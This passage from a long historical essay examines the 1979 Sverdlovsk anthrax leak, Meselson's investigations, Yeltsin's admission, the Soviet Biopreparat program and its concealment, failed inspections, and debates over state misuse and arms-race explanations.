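Meselson had doubted the American case since 1980, when the CIA asked him to examine it. Its sources were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. To explain the weeks of new cases, its analysts also had to suppose that a cloud of spores had killed the first victims and that meat from contaminated cattle had killed the later ones. Meselson pointed out that the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and this made him distrust the sources as a whole.

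An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk, apparently Donald Ellis of Northwestern University, said he had seen nothing unusual. The Soviet doctors named Ellis as an exchange scientist there from mid-April to mid-May 1979. His testimony is weak evidence, since he arrived after the worst days and could easily have missed a few dozen deaths in one district of a large city. Other scientists noted that even a real leak might have come from defensive research. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a fungal poison, known as yellow rain, in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other investigators helped show that this charge was unsubstantiated, which gave him another reason to be careful with accusations from the same agencies.

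The Soviet doctors gave detailed support for their explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. They gave Meselson original newspaper warnings about meat, an official report dated 25 May 1979 and an autopsy photograph, and showed him other photographs of swollen, bleeding intestines. They said that laboratory tests had matched the bacteria from the feed, the meat and the victims, although the methods, which compared the bacterium's outer capsule and its effect on mice, were crude by later standards. The explanation was not far-fetched, since contaminated feed had caused small anthrax outbreaks among American farm animals.

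Back in Washington in September 1986, he told officials from several agencies that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", but that the Soviets had not yet explained the outbreak satisfactorily and he wanted a team of experts to follow it up. In its comment on the meeting, the State Department said he had failed to ask the Soviets the "tough questions".

By April 1988 Meselson sounded more confident. He brought Soviet health officials to the United States to present their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, and called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it, while still asking for a thorough investigation. Einsel suspected that Moscow had timed its 1986 invitation to Meselson to influence that September's review conference on the BWC, and that the 1988 visit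 was meant to discredit the American charges. The invitation does appear to have been hurried, since the Soviet embassy telephoned Meselson on 23 August 1986 and he flew three days later. The journalists Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg later criticized him in their book *Plague Wars* for lending the Soviet account scholarly support.

The critics have a point, because Meselson gave much weight to evidence his hosts had chosen. He had also campaigned for years for a ban on biological weapons, so a proven Soviet violation would have hurt a treaty he cared about. But the intelligence agencies were also asking him to trust sources that no outside scientist could check, and he kept pressing for a visit that would let someone check both. *Matthew Meselson*, a profile by Brickley in The Scientist, describes him charming and nagging politicians on two continents for access between 1979 and 1992.

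Meselson's 1986 notes also contain a clue that he did not pursue. Nikiforov's photographs of later-stage victims showed black, dead lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines. Damage to the chest nodes later led the pathologists to suspect inhalation. The doctors had told Meselson that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged, and he wrote in the same notes that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields. He proposed bringing medical specialists to Moscow.

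Both sides also underestimated the incubation period, which led American analysts to add contaminated meat to their theory and gave Meselson a reason to doubt that a cloud of spores had caused the outbreak.

### What changed their minds

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Russian journalists began to publish what residents had been saying. On 22 August 1990 Natalya Zenova, in the weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta, blamed a secret military facility for the outbreak and called for a legislative inquiry. CIA analysts thought Yeltsin's past as Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might force Moscow to offer a new explanation, but warned that a recent clean-up of the facility might prevent a proper investigation. After a second Literaturnaya Gazeta article in October 1991, a Russian legislator sent Yeltsin *A Deputy's Request*, which blamed a leak of bacteriological weapons from the facility and said that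 Yeltsin knew this as well as the legislator did.

Even then, Meselson had trouble getting access. According to the embassy cable, he first asked Alexei Yablokov, Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and public health, who replied that there was no point in disturbing the "skeletons in the closet". A Moscow institute and the university in Sverdlovsk sponsored the visit instead. Officials welcomed the team at first, then began to cancel meetings. The team met no veterinarians and was stopped from entering a rural district where animals had reportedly died. The head of Compound 19 wrote that Moscow had not given him permission to meet the Americans.

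The autopsy evidence changed the team's view. Local pathologists showed the team pictures of chest damage in most of the victims they had examined. A pathologist on the team told the embassy that this mattered so much because the pictures available before had shown only intestinal damage. The map of workplaces came later and pointed to the source.

Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four Soviet doctors present, interpreted for Meselson at the 1986 Moscow meeting. She joined his 1992 expedition and co-authored the 1994 paper that overturned the Soviet account. It is unclear whether her senior colleagues lied to the Americans or had been misled themselves. On 15 June 1992 the security scholar John Steinbruner (1992) wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg that the answer would depend partly on whether the KGB had said in 1979 that the spores traveled through the air. If it had not, he thought, the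 doctors' 1988 account might have been accurate but incomplete. That charitable reading is hard to accept given the autopsies, because the doctors had told American audiences that there were no inhalation cases at all.

### What Yeltsin said

Yeltsin made his admission in an interview with Komsomolskaya Pravda on 27 May 1992. Few people noticed it until a senior Russian official pointed it out to a Washington Post reporter, whose article the Los Angeles Times carried that June. Some later accounts dismiss the admission as a translator's footnote in the English edition of Yeltsin's autobiography.

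When an interviewer asked Yeltsin why he had kept quiet about weapons work in Sverdlovsk, he answered that nobody had asked him. He said the official conclusion had blamed "some dog", but the KGB had later admitted that "our military development was the cause". He said he had gone to the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the facilities scrapped. Yeltsin said he learned afterwards that the laboratories had just moved elsewhere. He added that he had told the American, British and French leaders that the program was still under way, and that he had since banned it.

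Writers sometimes merge this interview with another of Yeltsin's remarks, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush". Wampler and Blanton's main text places the remark in the May interview, but their footnote traces it to a newspaper article of 30 April. Yeltsin was talking about test sites where researchers were exposing wild animals to anthrax, and he did not mention the 1979 outbreak.

Yeltsin's interview was a real admission, but he was repeating what the KGB had told him and did not describe how the spores got out. He also had reasons to speak. The Russian press had printed about a dozen articles in the previous year alleging a cover-up, some of which raised the question of what he had known, and his answer blamed the KGB and the military. Still, he had little to gain abroad by inventing a weapons program that his own government would then have to dismantle.

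Other Russian statements need to be read with the same caution. *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy* (Knoph and Westerdahl, 2006) re-examined several well-known ones and found that, in context, they admitted neither an offensive program nor a breach of the BWC. Yeltsin went further about the program in his newspaper interview, accepting that weapons work had been under way, but an interview is not a declaration under the treaty.

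### Russia's position since 1992

On 4 April 1992, before the interview, Yeltsin signed a law to improve pensions for the families of people who had died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Its title gives the disease, city and year, but not the cause of the outbreak. The increase was due from 1 May, but in June the families told Meselson's team that they had received nothing. Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that the families apparently never had.

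Yeltsin could admit a leak in 1992 because the state that had concealed it no longer existed. But the army's biological institutes survived, and some of their officers had careers to defend. In a 1998 newspaper interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had become deputy director of the Sverdlovsk institute in 1985, denied that it had caused the outbreak. He said that in 1979 it had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for vaccine testing, and that nobody on the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill. The government's compensation list, however, includes five residents of the compound. Yevstigneyev had also compared three explanations on a computer (a leak, a natural epidemic, and sabotage intended to discredit the institute), and reported that sabotage scored highest.

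Sabotage would be a clear case of misuse, with foreigners as the culprits and the Soviet army as a victim. Petrov, Supotnitskiy and a co-author argued at length for this explanation in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (2001). They claimed that an airborne release should have caused an outbreak that was concentrated near the compound and ended within days, that the victims carried strains from North America and South Africa, and that the American broadcaster Voice of America had reported the leak on 5 April 1979, before any doctor had confirmed anthrax.

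The long incubation period explains the outbreak's duration. Okinaka and colleagues later found a single dominant strain, from a group common in Europe and Asia. The alleged broadcast is hard to reconcile with declassified documents showing that, six months later, CIA analysts still treated an accident as one possible explanation for the rumors.

The Russian government has not publicly settled on any of these versions. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* describes the cause as an open question in Russia, despite Yeltsin's testimony. The government is firmer in denying that it has a biological weapons program. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports its claim that it has no stockpile and carries out no illegal development or production. The US State Department rejected that claim in an April 2021 report, concluding that Russia maintains an offensive program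 in violation of the BWC (quoted in NDU Press, 2023). On 6 March 2022, the Russian foreign ministry announced that it had evidence of an emergency clean-up at an American-funded military biological program in Ukraine (Pollack, 2022, *In the pages of the Nonproliferation Review*). American officials called the claim disinformation.

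## Was the leak a product of state misuse?

Whether the leak was a product of state misuse depends on what the anthrax at Compound 19 was for and how much of it the army kept there. The same spores could have leaked from a lawful vaccine laboratory and killed the same people, but governments would then have called the event an accident, and the Soviet Union would have broken no treaty. Most of the testimony comes from the program's civilian branch, so applying it to the military plant requires some inference.

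### How a medicine maker hid a weapons program

Biopreparat's method of concealment dates from the 1950s. In his 2021 history of the organization, Anthony Rimmington, a British historian of Soviet biological weapons, traced it to factories that Khrushchev's government built for ordinary microbiological products. They had hidden capacity that the army could switch to weapons in wartime. Work on the first, at Berdsk near Novosibirsk, began in 1957, and a 1958 decree ordered a second at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. That year the Ministry of Defense also set up a technical bureau to develop such plants and keep their military equipment ready.

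On 24 April 1974 the Soviet agency for the microbiological industry signed the order that created Biopreparat. Two months later Biopreparat took over the Berdsk and Omutninsk factories, and most of the military bureau's key staff moved to Biopreparat. The three men who ran it between 1974 and 2001 were all reserve officers, two of them generals. Ministry of Defense people had built Biopreparat and were running it, but Soviet officials could call it civilian because it did not belong to the ministry.

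Estimates of Biopreparat's staff run from 30,000 to 40,000. It had five main research institutes, three pilot plants, five production plants and several design bureaus. The whole Soviet program, including the institutes of the army and other ministries, may have employed up to 65,000 people. These totals do not show how many people worked on weapons. By 1988 Biopreparat had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, so many of its employees did civilian work. This work also made the cover story hard to challenge, because it was most of what a visitor saw.

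The army tested and stored the weapons, and its main institutes, at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, worked with established disease agents. Biopreparat's institutes tried to create new strains that would resist antibiotics or affect the body in unfamiliar ways, and its factories mostly stood in reserve for a war. Compound 19 therefore belonged to the older, more conventional side of the program. The ordinary strain that Sahl and colleagues found fits such a plant, but it would also fit a vaccine laboratory.

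### The scientists who talked

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France. He gave Western governments their first detailed account of the network, which was much larger than their analysts had suspected. His testimony is stronger evidence about his own institute than about the army's, which he had no authority to inspect. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush used his account to press Gorbachev for access, and he agreed.

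In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, at Obolensk, Lyubuchany, Leningrad and Koltsovo. Their hosts denied any weapons work. Staff had stripped laboratories of equipment before the visit, and the large production tanks were clean and sterile. The clean tanks prove little, since civilian factories also clean theirs. Stronger evidence came from Koltsovo, where a junior employee told the British microbiologist David Kelly that the institute was working with smallpox virus. More senior staff then denied it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had approved only one Soviet site to keep the virus, in Moscow. The employee had no obvious reason to invent the claim in front of foreign inspectors.

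Ken Alibek was one of the Soviet officials who dealt with those visitors. He had worked near the top of Biopreparat, and he described the program after moving to the United States in 1992, publishing a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. He had also run the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, which took over anthrax production from Sverdlovsk, so he had a closer connection to Compound 19 than any other public witness. He confirmed Pasechnik's main claims. The two men held different posts and left separately for different countries, but they had worked in the same organization and may have heard the same stories there.

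Some of Alibek's claims are doubtful. He suggested that the Red Army had spread tularemia, a disease that people catch from rodents, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. The historian Erhard Geissler and others pointed out that the region had outbreaks in 1938 and in the winter of 1941–42, and that there is no known German or Soviet wartime record of such an attack. Alibek also said that the Soviet military had prepared long-range missiles to carry biological agents, but it is still unclear whether the military ever had any that worked.

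He told the American documentary series Frontline (*The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*) that the leak could have killed hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. The known cases do not support that figure. Sverdlovsk had about 1.2 million inhabitants, and if all of them had faced the 2.2 percent risk of the workers in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, about 26,000 would have fallen ill.

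Alibek later worked for American biodefense companies, which stood to benefit if the Soviet program looked frightening. His claims are weakest about events he did not witness and effects that nobody measured. He is more reliable about the plants he ran and the people he worked with, where other witnesses support him.

Igor Domaradskij's account is a useful check on Alibek's because Domaradskij never emigrated. A microbiologist who had directed the anti-plague institutes at Irkutsk and Rostov, he joined the secret scientific council that guided the new program in the 1970s and later worked at Obolensk. He published a memoir privately in Moscow in 1995, and an English version, *Biowarrior*, in 2003. He confirmed the council, the civilian cover and the military's control, but he thought the program had achieved little for its enormous cost. Alibek describes a far more formidable enterprise.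 Their disagreement matters for judging how dangerous the Soviet Union was, but not for judging whether it broke the BWC, which applies whether or not the work succeeds.

Historians have since combined these accounts. Leitenberg and Zilinskas relied heavily on interviews with former program scientists for their 2012 history, so it shares some of the memoirs' weaknesses. Rimmington relied more on decrees and other published records, which helped him show that the civilian factories had a military purpose long before 1974. Some papers of Vitaly Kataev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, reached the Hoover Institution in California. They show that in the last years of the Soviet Union, senior officials discussed what to tell foreign governments about the program.

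Together, this evidence leaves little doubt that the Soviet Union ran an offensive program after it ratified the BWC in 1975. But Pasechnik, Alibek and Domaradskij never worked at Compound 19, so their testimony cannot show what its staff were doing on 2 April 1979.

### Why the inspections never reached Compound 19

The best chance to find out came in 1992. On 11 April Yeltsin issued a decree that made biological work in breach of the BWC illegal in Russia. In September Russia, Britain and the United States published a joint statement, which began the trilateral process. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, closed its test site, halved the staff of its military biological programs and dissolved the defense ministry department responsible for the offensive program.

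The statement amounts to an admission of some kind, because a government can only end research it has been doing. That year Russia also filed a declaration with the United Nations that dated a past offensive research program from 1946 to March 1992, seventeen years after the BWC took effect. The declaration left out much of what the defectors had described, including the production of weapons. Knoph and Westerdahl warn that Russian statements from this period admit less than they first appear to, and their warning still applies here. Neither document says that the Soviet Union violated the BWC or mentions how people in Sverdlovsk died.

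Under the joint statement, British and American teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, take samples and interview staff. Russian teams would then make comparable visits in Britain and the United States. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group to draw up rules for reciprocal visits. Teams from each side visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. The working group never agreed on the rules, and the process had stopped by about 1996.

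Several things contributed to the failure. The statement was a political promise with no deadline or penalty, and the Russian army, which had most to hide, could block progress by disputing the rules. Reciprocity also let Russian officials visit American and British pharmaceutical plants and answer with complaints about what they found there, while the companies worried about their trade secrets. Washington and London wanted Yeltsin's cooperation on nuclear weapons and had reason not to press him too hard over biological ones. The magazine Arms Control Today (2005) reported that the State Department was also concerned that former Soviet germ weapons officials still held influential positions.

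The order of the visits probably did the most damage. The three governments opened the civilian branch first, although defectors had already described it in detail, and left the military branch for later negotiation. With access to Compound 19 in 1993, inspectors could have asked former staff what the building had produced and compared their answers. This would not have guaranteed an answer, because the army had moved its anthrax production elsewhere and had fourteen years to clean up.

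### Was it a vaccine laboratory?

Compound 19's officials, and later General Yevstigneyev, said that its anthrax was for vaccine work, which the BWC permits. To test whether a vaccine protects against inhaled anthrax, researchers must expose animals to airborne spores that can cause the disease, so a lawful laboratory could have had dangerous spores in the air of a sealed room.

The size of the leak does not refute this defense, because a vaccine laboratory could also have released the small amount that Meselson's team estimated. Even if the larger American estimates of the leak were right, they would not show what the army kept in the building.

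The site's function and its replacement are evidence against the vaccine story. Zilinskas describes the institute as a mass producer of pathogens, and his and Leitenberg's sources place the fault in a production building. The replacement plant, at Stepnogorsk, is much better documented because Kazakhstan became independent in 1991 and let American officials inspect the plant and later help dismantle it. Its estimated wartime capacity was around 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. The Soviet government would have had no reason to replace a vaccine laboratory with a plant like that.

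Yeltsin's admission points the same way, although he was repeating what the KGB had told him. The official secrecy is weaker evidence than one might expect, because Soviet governments also hid accidents at sites that broke no treaty. They kept silent for three decades about the 1957 nuclear waste explosion near Kyshtym, also in the Urals, which contaminated a large area.

Compound 19 was therefore very likely producing anthrax for weapons in 1979, in breach of Article I of the BWC, and the Soviet Union had very likely also failed to destroy or convert the plant as Article II required. This conclusion rests on the plant's history and the testimony of people who were not there, and a single credible record from the production building could still change it.

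The leak might have come from vaccine research, which a weapons institute can also do. The monkey experiments that Meselson hypothesized could have been meant either to design a weapon or to test a vaccine. If the spores came from a permitted experiment in a forbidden plant, the state would still have broken the treaty, but the deaths would be less directly connected to the breach. Accounts that place the fault in the production building make a vaccine experiment less likely as the source but do not rule it out.

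### Can a weapon that nobody used be misuse?

As far as anyone has shown, the Soviet state never attacked anyone with the anthrax from Sverdlovsk. A defender of the program could argue that a state does not misuse weapons by merely possessing them. Countries with nuclear weapons keep warheads for decades hoping never to fire them, and few people would call every warhead a misuse of physics. On this view, Soviet leaders had built a deterrent, and a mechanical failure caused all the harm.

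The usual reply is that the BWC bans possession itself, so the Soviet Union had already breached it before the leak. The US State Department (2025) applies a similar test in its annual report on arms control compliance. It defines a state biological warfare program as an effort that the country's leadership approves in order to obtain agents "for use or potential use as a weapon". Actual use is only one of the signs it lists, along with research, production plants, and training or plans for use.

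The legal reply shows that the Soviet Union broke its word, but it makes misuse depend on when the work was done. Compound 19 had been doing similar work for decades, and that work was lawful until the treaty took effect in 1975. If the work was misuse only because it was illegal, a leak in 1974 would not have been a product of misuse, even though the plant, its purpose and the danger to the neighbors would have been the same.

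A stronger reply is based on the plant's purpose. Its staff were using microbiology to prepare to infect people, and that was already a use of the technology, whether or not an order to attack ever came. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse includes unethical ends and does not mention law. The nuclear comparison is still a difficulty, because someone who thinks that deterrence can justify a nuclear arsenal may think it could have justified this one. The BWC is a better answer to that view than a general appeal to ethics, because its parties, including the Soviet Union, had agreed that no purpose could justify these weapons. The treaty therefore supports the charge of misuse by ruling out deterrence as an excuse, even if the treaty is not what made the program wrong.

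The charge of misuse falls on the leadership and on the officers and scientists who knew the program's purpose. Most employees did not know it. If a technician did leave a filter off, that was careless, but the technician may not have known what the spores were for. The State Department's phrase "leadership-approved" correctly assigns responsibility to the leadership.

State misuse explains why a plant full of anthrax stood in a large city. It does not explain why unfiltered air escaped, since staff at a vaccine laboratory could also forget a filter, but it may explain part of the death toll. According to Frontline, Alibek said that staff soon noticed the mistake. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until nine days after the release, when the most common incubation period was already ending. If the army had told the city's doctors on 2 April what had escaped and in which direction, they would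 have had about a week to give antibiotics to people in the path of the cloud before most patients fell ill.

An institute with nothing illegal to hide would have found that call much easier to make, though it might still have stayed silent, as the managers at Kyshtym did. Nobody knows for certain whether the staff understood at once that spores had left the building. The treaty breach gave the army another strong reason to say nothing, but nobody can tell how many of the 66 people who died would have lived if the commander had been more honest.

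### The American finding and Russia's reply

The State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program that violates Articles I and II. Its April 2025 report said the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled" and has since evolved. The Washington Times (2025) described the report as the last produced under the Biden administration. In October 2026, CBN's *U.S. Presses Moscow for Answers After Mysterious Death at Russian Pathogen Lab* still cited it as the American conclusion.

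The report gives several reasons. Each year the parties to the BWC exchange information about their biological facilities. Russia has repeatedly answered "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research and has never listed its military biological sites. Its laws make it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. In 2024 it continued to renovate a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which worked on turning viruses into weapons in Soviet times. The institute in Yekaterinburg that succeeded Compound 19's belongs to the same military organization.

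These facts show concealment and investment, but they do not show a weapon. The report says only that the renovated buildings "could support" an offensive program, and it notes that further information may exist at a higher classification. Readers without a security clearance therefore have to take part of the finding on trust, and the same government's 1980 assessment of Sverdlovsk was right about the accident but wrong about much of the detail. On the other hand, the State Department does not accuse every rival of a violation. It uses that word for Russia and North Korea, but it reports only concerns about China and a lack of information on whether Beijing ever eliminated its old program. It also admits that it is difficult to separate permitted medical and defensive research from forbidden work in Iran.

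The charge against Russia also predates the current hostility over Ukraine. Arms Control Today reported in 2005 that the State Department had accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive biological weapons program, partly because Russia resisted giving information. The department also implied that Russia might be using its right to do defensive research as cover for offensive work, as the Soviet program had done.

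Russia denies having a program, and lately its officials have put more effort into accusing others. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a Russian newspaper report from 2026, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that Washington and Kyiv cannot dispute Russia's evidence about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The report also notes that the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about BWC violations by either country, and that the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November. It adds that Tulsi Gabbard, then about to step down as the American director of national intelligence, published material in June 2026 about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is not in itself a violation, so the accusers would have to show the purpose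 and the quantities, as Russia's own accusers do.

On 23 September 2026 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called for a binding protocol to the BWC with effective verification, according to *Лаврову привидівся "біонапад" на РФ*, a report in Focus, a Ukrainian outlet hostile to Moscow. Russia has the better record on this in public diplomacy, since the United States rejected a draft of such a protocol in 2001. But Russia has not opened its military institutes, which it could do without a protocol if it wanted to prove its innocence. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, blames the lack of verification for turning the treaty into "an arena for political accusations". It notes that Germany, which Russia accused in May 2026 of running a military biological program in Ukraine, did not submit its annual report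 that year, for the first time in 40 years.

A death in Siberia shows how little outsiders can still learn. Daria Shipilova, a 28-year-old technician at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, died on 2 October 2026, according to CBN. Russian authorities said the cause was pneumonia of unknown origin and denied that she had caught plague. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, reported that officials had initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. The Ukrainian agency UNN, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article in *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, reported that Russia gave no further details in response to five WHO requests and that the defense ministry had paid for new equipment at the institute.

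The anti-plague institutes' original task was to control disease, and they still do this, but Soviet governments also drew them into military work. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Reading Russia's Silence*, a summary of an expert panel, the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz asks what laboratory mishap could have infected Shipilova if she had plague, and what justified such a sweeping response if she had ordinary pneumonia. He also asks whether the secrecy reflects something worse than the habits of a police state. ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026) reported on 10 October that the WHO still did not know what had killed her.

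## Did an arms race cause the Soviet program?

In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and neither dares to stop first. The Soviet biological program does not fit this pattern after 1969, because its main rival had stopped. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive program on 25 November 1969, and by the end of 1971 Soviet leaders had approved the expansion that produced Biopreparat.

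### The American renunciation

Nixon's decision followed a National Security Council review begun in May 1969, during a public controversy over chemical and biological weapons. An essay in The New York Review of Books partly credits Meselson, who sent a memorandum that September to Henry Kissinger, his friend and former Harvard colleague. Meselson argued that an American program would pioneer technology that would leak out and help other states make such weapons.

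The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and converted the facilities. The U.S. Army's history of its biological warfare programs labels the years 1969 to 1972 "Disarmament and Phase Down" and covers only defensive research after that. The Army's account of its own conduct isn't strong evidence, but Milton Leitenberg, in a 2014 statement to a U.S. House subcommittee, adds that Soviet intelligence apparently never found a secret American program between 1971 and 1992.

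"Arms race" describes the Soviet program better before 1969 than after, although the program did not begin as one. Soviet leaders set it up in 1928, after three wars in which disease had caused the Russian armies more casualties than weapons had. Leitenberg says no other country had such a program at the time, except possibly France. After 1945 the Soviet Union responded to foreign work. Its troops had captured staff of the large Japanese program in Manchuria, and its officials learned of the joint American, British and Canadian effort. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the writings of Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime program, were the main reason for the expansion of the 1950s. Compound 19 dates from this period.

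In August 1967 a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed the American chemical and biological programs and called for matching preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, found it listed in the index of a closed Moscow archive but could not get the text. The Americans had a large program in 1967, so the decree responded to a real competitor.

Yet by the late 1960s the Soviet program was stagnating. Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later worked at Obolensk, wrote that it was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. If they had won the argument, Compound 19 might have closed years before the leak. An explanation therefore has to account for why a struggling program grew just as its main foreign justification disappeared.

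### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's summary of a talk by Leitenberg in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Soviet officials were completely convinced that the United States would break the Biological Weapons Convention, because they would have done so in its place.

Zilinskas found support for this in interviews. All the former scientists from secret laboratories he and Leitenberg asked had attended KGB briefings, where officers told them that the Americans were doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. The official explanation for the public closures was that the Americans had moved the work from the old plants to universities and private companies, a claim nobody could disprove by visiting an old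 plant.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former weapons facilities that the Americans were converting into cancer laboratories. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial, and a reporter from *Science* guessed that the visitors still suspected secret work. The visit came after the Soviet decision to expand, so it could not have caused that decision, but Moscow missed a chance to reconsider.

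Soviet officers could also misread what Americans published. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college printed an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of long-standing work on "genetic weapons", but it appeared about six years after the decision.

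The evidence is much weaker on what the leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, had access to raw reports and must have known that the American program was over. The GRU also habitually gave the General Staff inflated figures on American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects. The KGB briefings show that the government wanted its scientists to believe in an American program, but it would have held them whether it believed in one itself or merely needed the scientists to keep working.

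### The American deception

The US government made the Soviet suspicion easier to hold. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to offer himself to Soviet intelligence as a traitor. He kept up the act for 21 years in what became known as Operation Shocker. David Wise, who wrote *Cassidy's Run* about the case, told C-SPAN that Cassidy, under FBI control, handed over 45,000 pages of secret documents. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, the material on nerve gas mixed genuine and fake data and was meant to sidetrack the Soviet chemical program.

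The deception also covered biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that the FBI and the army had been misleading Soviet intelligence about both kinds of weapon since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. Other government agencies did not know. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

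Writers often treat the biological messages as part of Operation Shocker, but Cassidy was probably not the only channel. Garthoff traced the messages to Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who secretly worked for the Americans. The teaser for his article, *Polyakov's Run* (2000), raises the question of whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to a report reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff told a Princeton conference that the Cassidy operation may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents.

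Leitenberg seems to have become firmer in his judgment over time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, his 2012 book with Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Two years later he concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that never mention the false reports.

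His evidence is suggestive but thin. Papers written fifteen years after the decision would not necessarily mention an old intelligence report, and most of his interviewees were probably too junior in 1971, or lacked the clearance, to know what had persuaded the General Staff. The timing doesn't rule out an effect, since the false messages reached Moscow during the two years in which Soviet leaders made the decision. Garthoff's case relies on a later date, January 1973, when the Soviet leadership intensified the work about eighteen months after the messages ended.

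It is harder to show that the deception was necessary. Soviet officials already expected the Americans to cheat, and the GRU exaggerated threats without American help. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and the deception isn't one of them. At most it gave advocates of the program a seemingly genuine secret report to show skeptics, but nobody has found evidence that they used one.

### The biologist and the general

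Soviet biology was weak in the late 1960s. From the 1930s until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the state had suppressed the field. Few Soviet microbiologists understood molecular biology when Western laboratories began to cut and recombine DNA.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, wanted to close the gap. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that weapons did not interest him and that he saw them as a way to gain influence and direct money to the scientists he favored. They recalled him saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal.

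Pasechnik, the first defector, said that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee urging it to apply the new biology to weapons on the scale of the Soviet nuclear project. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard of it from friends in the Academy. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute in Moscow has given the account some support. In an interview, he praised Ovchinnikov for convincing the country's leaders that work on "biosecurity" was needed, and said that three government decrees followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The director presented the work as protection against threats, as Russian officials generally do, but he agrees with the defectors that Ovchinnikov did the persuading.

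The General Staff, not scientists, decided whether to order a weapons program. Its main advocate for biological weapons was Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the program since the early 1950s. Some officers wanted to close it, and Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case, because the Americans had concluded that the weapons were of little military use. Smirnov could answer them with Ovchinnikov's warning that the Pentagon would apply genetic engineering. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told his colleagues that the Americans had lied and hidden their program in universities and companies.

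If that is right, the belief in American cheating was partly a product of domestic lobbying. Smirnov may have believed it sincerely, since people often believe claims that protect their life's work. There was little to correct him. According to a former Soviet defense analyst, the Politburo under Brezhnev let the military both define threats and decide which weapons to buy. Brezhnev disliked military matters. Once officials knew he favored a project, they carried it out without asking questions.

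More witnesses support the lobbying explanation than any other, but most of them were Biopreparat scientists. They knew Ovchinnikov as the founder of their network and had no access to the General Staff's discussions, so they would naturally credit him with the decision even if the generals had reasons of their own.

Soviet generals thought that the overall military balance favored the United States, and former planners described a habit of copying almost any new Western technology. The generals also worried about China, with which Soviet troops had fought on the border in 1969. One senior general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West, and many of the weapons scientists thought China was the intended target. Unlike the United States, China had not renounced biological weapons. But the rivalry with China doesn't make the program a biological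 arms race, because the generals feared the size of China's army and population, and the historians do not mention a Chinese biological arsenal that the Soviet Union was trying to match.

### A treaty without checks, in numbers

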